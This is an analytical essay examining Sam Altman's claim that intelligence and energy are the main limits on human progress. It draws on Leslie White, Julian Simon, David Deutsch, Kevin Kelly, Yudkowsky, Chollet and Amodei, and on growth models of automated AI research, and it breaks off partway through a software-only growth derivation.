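# Intelligence and energy as limits on human progress, and whether abundant AI would remove them

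## The claim that intelligence and energy limit progress, and how to test it

Economists and anthropologists have long asked what limits human progress. One answer, intelligence and energy, has gained support among people who build artificial intelligence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that the two "have been the fundamental limiters on human progress for a long time". By intelligence he means ideas, and by energy the ability to carry them out. He predicted that both would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With that abundance "and good governance", he wrote, people could in theory have anything else.

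The claim is worth testing only if "energy" means physical energy, such as electricity. If it means whatever it takes to carry out an idea, it includes steel, land, factories and time, and the claim can hardly be false, because whatever people lack, they lack either the knowledge or the means. With the physical meaning, the claim could be false, because a society could have plenty of ideas and electricity and still be short of something else. Altman goes on to discuss data centres and the price of electricity, which suggests he means physical energy.

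Altman had made a more modest version of the claim in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of 23 September 2024. Chris Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, quotes him as saying that with nearly limitless intelligence and abundant energy, "we can do quite a lot". By the following June, Altman had changed "quite a lot" to "anything else" and added a claim about the past and the bracket about governance. According to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, he also warned in the 2024 essay that AI would need a great deal of energy and many chips, and that if it stayed scarce, wars could follow and AI could end up as a tool for the rich.

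Altman does not define good governance, though the end of the 2025 essay gives some idea of what he means. He wants developers to solve the alignment problem first (getting AI systems to act on what people collectively want over the long term). Then he wants very capable AI to be cheap, widespread and not too concentrated in any person, company or country, within bounds that society sets. Altman mentions good governance in brackets, but everything else he promises depends on it, so it is also a limit on progress. His full sentence therefore includes three limits, and he promises abundance in only two of them, intelligence and energy.

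His mechanism starts with research. Scientists already tell him that they are two or three times more productive than before AI, and he gives most weight to research on AI itself. If researchers could do ten years of work in one year, or one month, they would find better algorithms and perhaps new kinds of computing hardware. People would also build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots would mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, chip plants and data centres. Revenue pays for the expansion in the meantime. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* describes the commercial side, in which cheaper intelligence makes more work worth doing and wider use brings in money for the next round of research and infrastructure.

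Once machines do most of the building, the power bill makes up much of what remains, and Altman accordingly expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity. He puts the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a million such queries would use $34 of electricity, which gives a sense of how low the floor is. (The figure is for an average query in mid-2025. A system that works for hours on a research problem uses far more.)

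If intelligence ends up costing roughly what its electricity costs, it is hard to treat intelligence and energy as separate limits. People are then in effect making intelligence out of energy and chips, and a shortage of power is a shortage of both. Altman seems to accept this. In October 2025, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him what one thing he would want more of in order to have more computing. "Electrons," he said, from natural gas in the short term and from fusion and solar power in the long term. Energy also depends on intelligence if AI helps people design and build power plants. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that calls for putting AI and energy "in a positive feedback loop", as quoted in The Free Market Futurist. Fortune (2023) reported that in the manifesto both become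 too cheap to be worth metering.

### Older versions of the pairing

The American anthropologist Leslie White had made energy the measure of civilisation long before. His law, published in 1943, was C = E × T, where C is the degree of cultural development, E is the energy a society harnesses per head per year, and T is the efficiency of the tools that use it. In *Modern Capitalist Culture*, published after his death, White explained the whole of history this way. For hundreds of thousands of years people had little energy beyond their own muscles, and culture barely developed. Farming and herding began around 8000 BC, and cities, writing and metallurgy followed, before a long plateau. White thought that by 1700 Europe had nearly reached the limit of what muscle, wind and water allowed, and that James Watt's steam engine of 1769 opened the next stage.

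White's formula includes intelligence through T, which is largely a matter of know-how. He still ranked intelligence second to energy. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, quotes him calling energy the primary factor and tools merely its servants. The formula doesn't support that ranking, because doubling T increases the product exactly as much as doubling E.

A worse problem is that C has no unit of its own. White judged how far a culture had evolved largely by how much energy it captured, so the law is nearly a definition, which no historical evidence could contradict. If C instead stands for how well a society works, historical evidence can contradict the law, and sometimes does. *Culture and Energy Usage*, an encyclopedia article on White and his successors, compares Ireland with New Zealand using figures from 1976. The two countries burned similar amounts of fossil fuel per person, yet observers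 often cited Ireland as stagnant and New Zealand as smoothly run and fair. The article also cites the sociologist Fred Cottrell, who wrote in 1955 that available energy limits what people can do and influences what they will do. His claim seems easier to defend because it treats energy as a limit and leaves open how close a society gets to it.

Before Altman paired intelligence with energy, the economist Julian Simon had stressed the importance of people and energy. In *When Will We Run Out of Oil?*, a chapter of *The Ultimate Resource 2* (1996), he called energy "the master resource" because it lets people turn one material into another. He argued that if energy were cheap enough, people could desalinate seawater, irrigate deserts and extract minerals from the sea, and eventually make every other resource plentiful. His "ultimate resource" was people, and a passage reprinted by the Institute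 for Energy Research singles out young people with skill, spirit and liberty. *Resources and Population* (1996) explains how the two are connected. In his account, a shortage raises prices, which leads people to search for solutions. Most fail, but a few find a new source or a substitute, and everyone ends up better off than if the shortage had never happened.

Simon backed this in 1980 by betting the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would get cheaper over ten years. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals. The real prices of all five fell, by amounts ranging from 3 per cent for nickel to 72 per cent for tin, according to David Henderson's biography of Simon for Econlib. The result is evidence against the forecast of growing scarcity, at least for those metals in that decade. It is much weaker evidence that ingenuity lowered the prices, since slack demand also lowers prices.

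In *Population Growth, Natural Resources, and Future Generations*, a later chapter of the same book, Simon wrote that the key constraint is human imagination working together with educated skills. He was less worried about energy. He thought that even if oil cost $50 a barrel instead of about $15, as it did in 1993, people would hardly notice the difference in their standard of living. Yet he also held that the entire economy would come to a halt without energy. He added a condition, much like the one Altman put in brackets, that imagination flourishes only where the political and legal order leaves people free to use their talents, with secure property and fair rules for all.

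### Three claims in one sentence

Altman's sentence contains three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

- **The historical claim:** intelligence and energy were the inputs that held progress back.
- **The abundance claim:** AI can make both plentiful, on Altman's timetable in the 2030s.
- **The no-other-limit claim:** once both are plentiful, little else apart from governance will hold progress back.

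The historical claim does not imply the no-other-limit claim, because other limits can still hold back progress once intelligence and energy are abundant. Altman gave an example himself. When Cowen suggested that AI would struggle to make homes cheaper, because of land and legal restrictions on building, Altman agreed that housing looked very hard and that AI had no direct way to tackle the problem any time soon. He also thought that people might take a long time to get comfortable with AI making decisions, since they trust other people more. Land and trust are neither intelligence nor energy, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made a longer list of such limiting factors.

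A defender could reply that building restrictions come under governance, and they do, as do drug approval and planning permission. But the more the governance condition covers, the less the claim promises, because the benefits of abundant intelligence and energy would then depend on political change that neither guarantees.

### The economists' terms, and a worked example

The *binding input* is the input for which a 1 per cent increase would raise output most at the present mix of inputs. Percentage increases allow a fair comparison between inputs measured in different units, such as researchers and kilowatt-hours. The *cost share*, s, is the fraction of total spending that goes to a given input or group of tasks, and it gives a rough estimate of this effect. Firms that minimise costs adjust their spending until an extra dollar adds the same output whichever input it buys. In a competitive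 market where doubling all inputs doubles output, 1 per cent more of an input therefore raises output by about s per cent. If energy took 5 per cent of spending, 1 per cent more energy would add about 0.05 per cent to output.

This clears up the puzzle in Simon. An indispensable input can have a small cost share if it is cheap. A little more of it then adds little, even though losing it entirely would be disastrous.

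Cost shares describe the effects of small changes, but Altman is talking about enormous ones. Those effects depend heavily on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Formally, it is the percentage by which users shift the ratio between two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ stays below 1 and the other inputs are fixed, output cannot exceed some finite limit, however much of one input people add.

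Take two inputs, X and Z, with equal weight. Both start at 1, and so does output, Y. Now let X grow while Z stays at 1. Suppose first that output is the harmonic mean of the inputs, for which σ = 0.5:

Y = 2 / (1/X + 1/Z)

If output is instead the simple average, Y = (X + Z) / 2, then σ is infinite. The geometric mean, Y = √(X × Z), lies between these two cases, with σ = 1. White's formula is an example of this middle case because it also multiplies its inputs.

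| X (with Z = 1) | Harmonic mean, σ = 0.5 | Geometric mean, σ = 1 | Simple average, σ infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| infinite | 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

An infinite amount of X only doubles output under the harmonic mean, whereas output has no ceiling under the simple average. Yet cost data from the starting point could not distinguish the cases, because both inputs have a cost share of one half in each. A 1 per cent increase in X also adds half a per cent to output in every case, and even doubling X separates them only modestly. Small increases in intelligence or energy are therefore a poor guide to what abundance would do, and most of the available evidence comes from such increases.

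The harmonic mean describes any job whose steps have to follow one another. Suppose a research project takes a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes instantaneous, the project still takes six months, so researchers only double their pace. The experiments are now a *weak link*, an essential task that stays slow or scarce and so limits the output of the whole process. The simple average suits inputs that can replace each other, like two mines that yield the same ore. If one mine becomes limitless, nobody needs the other. Research could lie anywhere between these extremes. Better thinking might let scientists skip some of the experiments, which would shorten the remaining six months.

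As one input becomes abundant, output also depends more on the other. Once X has reached 10 in the harmonic case, 1 per cent more X adds only about 0.09 per cent to output, while 1 per cent more Z adds about 0.91 per cent. Altman expects two inputs to become abundant, so representing the no-other-limit claim requires a third input of equal weight, held at 1. If the other two grow without limit, the harmonic mean of the three approaches 3. Tripled output would be a large gain, but well short of "anything else". Growth economists' weak-link models extend the calculation to many tasks of unequal weight.

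*Total factor productivity* is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain, and economists often use it as a measure of technical progress. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent, hours worked by 1 per cent and capital by 4 per cent, and workers receive 65 per cent of income. Labour then accounts for 0.65 percentage points of output growth and capital for 1.4, which leaves 0.95 points of productivity growth. Because productivity growth is calculated as a remainder, it includes any errors in the other figures. The calculation also omits energy as an input, so it cannot be used to tell whether better ideas or cheaper power caused a decade of fast productivity growth.

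### What each kind of evidence can show

The historical claim depends mostly on economic history, and it is hard to test because energy and knowledge grew together. White and Simon both wrote about England's turn to coal. White treats energy as the cause, with fuel and the steam engine starting a new era. Simon begins earlier, with a sixteenth-century wood shortage that pushed people to overcome the impurities in coal and develop blowing machines for smelting. In his account, the ideas came first and the energy followed. Both accounts fit the events, so to choose between them historians need places that gained one input without the other, and these are hard to find.

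Engineers can test part of the abundance claim by calculating how fast machines could multiply, given the materials, energy and labour needed to build a power plant or a robot. The result is an upper bound, because such calculations usually leave out permits, finance and demand for the output.

The claim that only intelligence and energy limit progress is the hardest to test, and the relevant methods provide different kinds of evidence. A philosophical argument about whether thinking can replace observation might show whether a barrier is real, but it can't be used to estimate the size of its effect. Growth theory can, once someone chooses a value for σ, and the table above shows how much the results depend on that choice.

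Controlled experiments give the clearest evidence of cause and effect. Researchers randomly assign AI tools and compare people who got them with people who did not. This measures the effect on one kind of task over hours or months, with the rest of the process unchanged. Altman's report of scientists who feel two or three times more productive has no comparison group, and it concerns individual output, which can rise even if their field advances no faster. Fields where AI already does much of the thinking provide more direct evidence, because observers can see what slows the work once thinking is abundant. But people first applied AI to the problems that suited it, so these fields probably make AI look more useful than it would be elsewhere.

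Case studies of delay have the opposite bias, because authors choose cases where something took a long time. They can show that a weak link existed and how long people needed to get round it, but not how common such links are. Forecasts combine all this evidence with the forecaster's judgement, and they add little independent evidence until they can be checked against what happened.

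## Philosophical arguments: can thinking replace observation, and what counts as progress

In *Constructor Theory* (2012), the Oxford physicist David Deutsch makes the boldest case that knowledge is the only fundamental limit on progress. He wants to restate physics as an account of which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why. He calls such a transformation a task, and a task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it.

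Deutsch then considers what could stop people from performing a task that is physically possible. They may lack the knowledge or the wealth, which he calls a parochial obstacle. If instead the obstacle would remain whatever anyone learned, that fact would itself be a law of nature, and the task would have been impossible from the start. He concludes that people can achieve anything that physical law permits, given the right knowledge.

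Deutsch defines wealth as the set of transformations someone can carry out without creating new knowledge. He holds that wealth has always consisted mainly of knowledge, which makes a lack of wealth mainly a lack of knowledge rather than a second limit. He treats natural resources the same way in a talk, *What is our place in the cosmos?* (2005). A cube of intergalactic space the size of the solar system is dark and almost empty, yet it contains over a million tons of matter, enough for a space station full of scientists, who could get energy by fusing the hydrogen there into heavier elements. On his view, people can't live there only because they don't know how. Altman names energy as a fundamental limit, but Deutsch attributes a shortage of energy to a lack of knowledge.

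Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* discusses the complaint that Deutsch's claim is a tautology: if we know how to solve a problem, we know how to solve it. The claim does have some content, because it rules out the view that a cure for ageing breaks no physical law but that no one could ever learn how to make one.

### From "achievable" to "achievable soon"

Deutsch's argument contains no dates. He accepts that, through an accident of history, nobody may ever perform a given possible task. He also separates performing a task from building the necessary machine and finding its materials. For the task to be possible, some chain of steps must lead from natural materials to the machine, but the chain can be any length. Altman's timetable for the 2030s depends on how long that chain is.

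Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that no law of physics forbids a simple fusion reactor, so building one "can only be a matter of knowing how". The same claim would have been just as true in 1950.

Adding a deadline can make a possible task impossible. Researchers can find out how patients fare ten years after a treatment, but they can find out within one year only if some early sign predicts the later outcome, and whether such a sign exists depends on the human body. Deutsch's own theory allows for limits of this kind. In his example, turning a given mass of hydrogen into gold requires a minimum amount of energy, whatever anyone knows, and a task can require a minimum amount of time in the same way.

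Deutsch does not claim that progress will be quick. In the 2005 talk he said that survival depends on whether people create the relevant knowledge in time, and that creating knowledge takes evidence as well as matter and energy. He thought evidence was plentiful, since the evidence people used to test Newton's law of gravity had been falling on every square metre of the Earth for billions of years. If he is right, a much better thinker could make a lot of progress without waiting for new experiments.

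### Thinkism, and what a falling apple can settle

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *Thinkism* that thinking cannot replace observation. He attacks a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI solves protein folding in a few hours, orders custom proteins by post and has working nanotechnology within days. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that one only has to think about a problem hard enough to solve it. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading the existing literature, he argues, because the data are not there, and experiments on living things take months or years. In his view, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He adds that simulations don't remove the delay, since someone has to check them against the thing they simulate.

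These examples show that thinking is not enough, but not that progress would be slow. Kelly expects a superhuman AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly. Kelly (2017) later went further and disputed that intelligence can expand without limit and that superintelligence would solve most of our problems. He said there was no evidence for either assumption, which is a reason to doubt them but not evidence that they are false.

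Eliezer Yudkowsky argues the opposite through a story in *That Alien Message*. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In the story, people much cleverer than us receive a few crude pictures from another universe, ten years apart, and by the third picture they have worked out much of its physics. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. He writes that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

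Probability theory gives a way to test this. When data come in, the odds between two theories change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(data if Einstein is right) / P(data if Newton is right)

If both theories make the data equally likely, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how clever the observer is. A computational physicist who writes as titotal has analysed the apple video. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of two to three trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Anyone who saw the apples fall side by side without drifting together would have some reason to doubt that masses attract each other. The video would also look the same if it were filmed inside a spaceship accelerating at a constant rate.

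Distinguishing general relativity from Newtonian gravity is harder still. Near the Earth's surface, their predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion. That is about a nanometre over a one-metre fall, while a single webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. The observer would also have to estimate the strength of gravity from the same video, and a slightly different estimate would account for most of the difference between the two theories.

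Yudkowsky could accept all this. He claimed only that the reasoner would be considering general relativity, perhaps as a less likely hypothesis than Newton's theory, and he noted that we can't learn anything about a quantity from data uncorrelated with it. Einstein did start from the similarity between gravity and the effects of being in an accelerating box. Thinking can produce a theory from very little data, but to find out whether the theory is true, people need observations that its rivals would predict differently.

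Sometimes they already have such data. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, by what astronomers now put at about 43 arcseconds a century. Nobody had a good explanation until Einstein's in 1915. For 56 years, then, the decisive measurement was in print and the theory was missing, and better thinking might have shortened the wait. (Einstein also built on experiments with light and electricity, some of them later than 1859.)

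Testing the bending of starlight, by contrast, required new observations. General relativity predicts that light grazing the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what a Newtonian calculation gives, and no existing record was precise enough to tell the two apart. Astronomers had to photograph stars during a total eclipse, and more intelligence would not have made the next one come sooner. Rain spoiled an attempt in 1912 and the outbreak of war spoiled another in 1914, so they did not get their result until 1919.

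### How close people are to the best possible use of data

Yudkowsky also gives a formal limit. A yes-or-no answer cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Suppose a disease has 1,000 equally likely causes, and each yes-or-no experiment takes six months. Testing one cause at a time would take about 500 experiments on average, or 250 years. If researchers can design each experiment to rule out half the remaining causes, they need about ten experiments, or five years, and no reasoner, however intelligent, can do better than that on average.

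If the ten experiments don't depend on one another's results, ten laboratories could run them at once and finish in six months. Finishing sooner would require a faster kind of experiment. In real research, though, the true cause may not be on the list, and often no experiment splits the list in half.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, bases his view of intelligence on this kind of limit. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, allowing for how hard the skills are to generalise. In March 2026, in posts quoted by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet argued that if intelligence is a conversion ratio, it has an upper bound, and raising it is more like "making the ball rounder" than making a tower taller. He thinks smart people are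 not quite at the bound but that further gains will be marginal. In the example above, going from 500 experiments to ten is a large gain in the ratio, but ten is the bound, and the dispute is over where people are between the two.

Coin tosses show why greater intelligence helps more with some problems than others. If a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the best strategy is to bet on heads every time, which wins 73 per cent of bets. A simple rule that learns from past tosses soon reaches this strategy, and no superintelligence could beat it by much. If the coin instead repeats the pattern heads, tails, tails, the simple rule learns only that tails is more common and wins two bets in three, while a person who spots the pattern wins them all. Yudkowsky used such sequences in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited a theorem that no method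 beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that the real world is full of patterns, so some reasoners are more general than others, and he saw no reason to think that humans are the most general possible.

Alex Towell argues in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that people miss some important patterns, and gives protein folding as an example. Chollet had said that people can make up for most of the machines' advantages in memory and speed with external tools. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still relate only about seven at a time, and a protein's shape depends on many interactions at once. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict those shapes where decades of human effort had largely failed. That counts against Chollet's bound for problems of this type, though AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had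 spent decades measuring, as Kelly would have expected. AI may have much less of an advantage in predicting elections. Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI won't forecast them meaningfully better than trained people can, because chance decides too much.

If Chollet is right about the bound, it limits how well one mind can reason. Altman, however, is promising a vast quantity of intelligence, and Smith points out that people can copy AI systems by building more data centres but can't copy scientists. Ten thousand researchers of ordinary ability can study more diseases than one genius can, though they still need laboratories.

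Chollet's older argument, in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), does concern quantity. He simulated researchers who enter a field one after another and pick the discoveries with the most impact for their effort. The first gained 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246. He concluded that self-improving AI would stagnate unless its resources grew exponentially. But he assumed a fixed stock of discoveries, and acknowledged that with an infinite stock, progress would be proportional to effort. The simulation doesn't show which assumption fits science.

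### Amodei's five limits, and whether intelligence gets round them

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei treats the question as one about economics. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at ten to a hundred times human speed, and asks how much faster progress would be. An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and he suggests asking in the same way about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task if everything else stayed the same. (The economist Benjamin Jones has a formal version of this idea.) Where the returns are low, some other input is limiting progress, and Amodei lists five candidates.

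Cells take time to grow, people take time to answer, and many experiments have to wait for earlier results. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex to predict. People also impose constraints through laws, habits and clinical trial rules, which Amodei thinks a well-behaved AI would respect. Physical laws also set limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

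Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, which limits how far ahead it can be predicted. If errors grow tenfold every five days, a measurement a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only 15 days, and another 15 days would require a further thousandfold improvement.

Amodei thinks only the physical laws on this list are absolute. The other factors hold intelligence back in the short run, but over time it "increasingly routes around" them. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build a bigger accelerator, or help a country run trials with less paperwork. In economists' terms, he expects the elasticity of substitution to be low at first and higher once people have had time to change their methods.

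His evidence comes from biology, where he thinks a few new tools and techniques account for most progress and more talented researchers could find them at least ten times faster. His main example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He says biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see how to use it. However, biologists noticed only the odd repeated sequences in 1987, and an experiment first showed that they were part of an immune system in 2007. Much of the delay was therefore spent waiting for evidence, which weakens his example, although someone might have thought of the experiment sooner.

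Other readers think Amodei is too cautious. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of his essay asked why AI should stay at the level of a million brilliant researchers for five to ten years, when it could become far smarter and more numerous. One expected energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if people went as fast as possible. Another doubted that anyone could be confident that most of the limits would remain after more intellectual work than civilisation has ever put into any topic. A commenter also argued that human-like robots alone could make experiments at least ten times faster.

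Amodei had anticipated this objection in a footnote, where he wrote that AI will probably help build better AI, but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the effect. This assumes what the commenters dispute, because improving AI matters a great deal if greater intelligence gets around the limits faster. The commenters' argument, however, depends on new methods that avoid slow steps in research, and they don't show that such methods exist. A robot can prepare a cell culture faster than a person can, for example, but the cells grow no faster. Both sides agree that some limits could be overcome, but how fast is an empirical question, and neither offers measurements.

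### What counts as progress

Even if most of the limits gave way, people could not all have everything they want, because some wants conflict. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch distinguished material goods, which an economy can produce in greater numbers for everyone, from *positional goods*, which are scarce by nature or by social arrangement, or which lose their value when too many people use them. A quiet beach and a place at the top of a profession are positional goods. A degree that gives its holder an advantage in applying for a job stops doing so once every applicant has one.

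Abundance can weaken this limit. Engineers could build artificial islands with more beaches, and people can invent new pursuits to excel at. But half the population will always be below the median. This doesn't refute Deutsch's argument, because no knowledge could make everyone richer than their neighbours, which is a logical contradiction, but it does mean that Altman's "anything else" needs qualifying.

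Positional goods also affect how economists measure progress. They calculate the growth of real consumption by weighting the growth of each good by its share of spending:

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + ...

Suppose manufactured goods make up 90 per cent of spending and their output grows by 50 per cent a year, while the rest of spending goes on things in fixed supply, such as beachfront land. Measured growth is 45 per cent. If people then have all the manufactured goods they want and spend 90 per cent of their money competing for the land, measured growth falls to 5 per cent, even though manufacturing output is still growing by 50 per cent a year.

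The economist Philip Trammell argues more generally that GDP, the usual measure of an economy's output, can diverge from prosperity. He accepts that people do better in countries with higher GDP and, within a country, in decades when it is higher. But he denies that this tells us much about which of two possible technological futures to prefer. He writes that if we could learn how two such futures differed by 2046, we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth.

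New goods are one reason. An economy that produces only food might grow by 10 per cent a year. If someone then invents the string quartet, and people choose to spend half their money on concerts, whose number grows by 2 per cent a year, measured growth drops to 6 per cent. People are better off for having the choice, but the formula includes the growth in the number of concerts and not the benefit of their invention.

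The order of events can also affect recorded growth. Suppose concerts take half of spending while food is scarce and 80 per cent once it is plentiful. A 10 per cent increase in concerts then adds 5 per cent to real consumption if it comes before the plentiful food, and 8 per cent if it comes after. Two histories can therefore end with the same goods but different recorded growth. Trammell shows that this can't happen if everyone has the same tastes and divides spending in the same proportions at every income. In practice, the proportions change with income, since the rich spend a smaller share on food than the poor.

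He does not quantify how weak the link between GDP and prosperity is, because that would require an agreed set of probabilities for different technological futures, and he doubts anyone could supply one. His examples do show that the link can fail, and he thinks self-replicating robots would make failure more likely. Prosperity could explode without GDP doing so, or GDP could explode without prosperity doing so, so growth figures may be a poor test of Altman's claim.

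Deutsch's definition of wealth avoids the trouble with new goods, because every invention adds to what people are able to do. In an interview with John Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he said that people will never be satisfied, even after they have eliminated everything that now seems a problem. But his definition makes wealth a set of abilities rather than a number, so one society is clearly wealthier than another only if it can do everything the other can and more. If only one can cure cancer and only the other can build cheap fusion plants, his definition doesn't rank them.

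## Growth theory: how machine researchers could speed up discovery

Like Deutsch, growth economists treat knowledge as the source of lasting growth, but they represent it by a single number, A, the stock of ideas. In the simplest model, output is Y = A × L, where L is the number of workers, so doubling A doubles what the same workers produce.

Ideas have this power because many people can use the same idea at once. A thousand farmers need a thousand tractors but only one tractor design, and a better design would help a million farmers as easily as a thousand. Output per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas, not the number per person. More tractors per farmer also raise output, but each one adds less than the last.

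### Where ideas come from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published the equation that most later work builds on, the *idea production function*:

dA/dt = δ × S^λ × A^φ

The left-hand side is the rate at which researchers produce new ideas. S is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) sets how productive each of them is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplication. If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers make ten times as many discoveries. If it is 0.5, they make only about three times as many, because they repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. A positive φ means existing ideas help on balance, as the microscope helped biologists. A negative φ means people have already made the easy discoveries and each new one takes more work.

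Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, g:

g = δ × S^λ / A^(1−φ)

Suppose φ is below 1 and the number of researchers grows at a rate n. The top of the fraction then grows at λn and the bottom at (1 − φ)g. The growth rate can stay constant only if the two are equal, so in the long run

g = λn / (1 − φ)

Neither δ nor S appears in this formula. Better researchers, or a larger but constant number of them, raise the stock of ideas without changing its long-run growth rate. If the number of researchers stops growing, discoveries continue, but g falls towards zero.

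If λ = 1 and φ = −2, ideas get much harder to find as they accumulate. When the number of researchers grows by 3 per cent a year, the stock of ideas then grows by 1 per cent a year. If the number of researchers rose tenfold overnight and then kept growing at 3 per cent, discovery would immediately run ten times as fast, but the speed-up would shrink as the extra researchers used up the easier ideas.

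| Years after the tenfold rise | Growth rate of ideas | Stock of ideas, compared with no rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 times |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.49 times |
| 25 | 1.7% | 1.79 times |
| 50 | 1.3% | 2.00 times |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.12 times |
| In the long run | 1.0% | 2.15 times |

The last figure is the cube root of ten. With φ = −2, the cube of A ends up proportional to the number of researchers, so ten times the researchers produce 2.15 times the ideas. People would be more than twice as rich as they would otherwise have been, but growth would return to its original rate. Adding a fixed number of AI researchers, however large, would have the same kind of effect. Growth would rise permanently only if the number of researchers kept growing faster than before, which human populations can't sustain for long but machines might.

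### When output buys researchers

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), add machines to this equation. In one version, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human research tasks each year. A fixed number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so their effective effort grows exponentially. This growth adds to n in the formula above, making long-run growth faster but still steady.

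Growth can accelerate once output pays for machines that do research, because the resulting ideas raise output and so pay for more machines. Suppose machines perform a share α of the tasks in producing goods and a share β of the tasks in research, with λ = 1 and an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. One per cent more ideas raises output by 1 per cent directly. If people invest a constant fraction of output, the number of machines then rises by 1 per cent too, which adds another α per cent to output, which pays for more machines again. The total is

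1 + α + α² + ... = 1 / (1 − α) per cent more machines.

Those machines also do research. One per cent more of them raises research effort by β per cent, and by the reasoning behind the table this eventually raises the stock of ideas by β / (1 − φ) per cent. The original 1 per cent has now gone all the way round the loop. If it comes back as more than 1 per cent, growth accelerates without limit:

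1 / (1 − α) × β / (1 − φ) > 1

With φ = −2 and machines doing a third of the work in producing goods, the product is only 0.5 even if machines do all of the research. Growth would explode only if they also did more than two-thirds of the work in producing goods. With φ = 0 instead, fully automating research gives 1.5, which is more than enough for growth to explode. In a review of this literature, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

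The condition can hold without full automation of either activity. When it does, the equations reach infinite output at a finite date, a *singularity*. Aghion and colleagues distinguish this from a milder explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. (Jones says in a note on his online copy that one step of the original proof was wrong, but that Philip Trammell found a correct one, so the condition stands.) An elasticity of 1 is a generous assumption. If it is lower, the tasks that only people can do hold back growth, which doesn't explode while a fixed share of tasks remains unautomated.

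Nobody knows what φ would be for machines. Research may get harder because each generation of scientists has more to learn before it reaches the frontier, and an AI that can take in far more of the literature than a person might avoid this problem. Research may also get harder because the best ideas have already been found. In that case, Aghion and colleagues write, AI might improve the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond", meaning that AI could get better at finding the remaining ideas but could not add to them.

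Looking at one field alone may understate how much AI could speed up discovery. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several fields of research whose discoveries make one another's work easier. Suppose, as a simplified case, that AI systems do all the research on both software and chips, and each doubling of total research effort yields 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of chip performance. Neither field could keep accelerating on its own. But the amount of AI labour depends on the two multiplied together, so it doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of effort, and progress accelerates as long as people can build the new chips fast enough.

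In the full model, growth explodes if feedback between fields and feedback through the economy together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation, calibrated to recent AI progress, that reaches a singularity within six years when machines do all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. They find that the result holds even if some tasks resist automation, as long as automation elsewhere advances fast enough.

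### Software alone

New chips need new factories, which take years to build, while a better program can go to work almost at once. Most of the 2026 models therefore ask whether AI research could accelerate on a fixed stock of computers. Let C be that stock and A the efficiency of the software, so that the number of AI researchers is S = C × A. The idea production function becomes

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(λ+φ)

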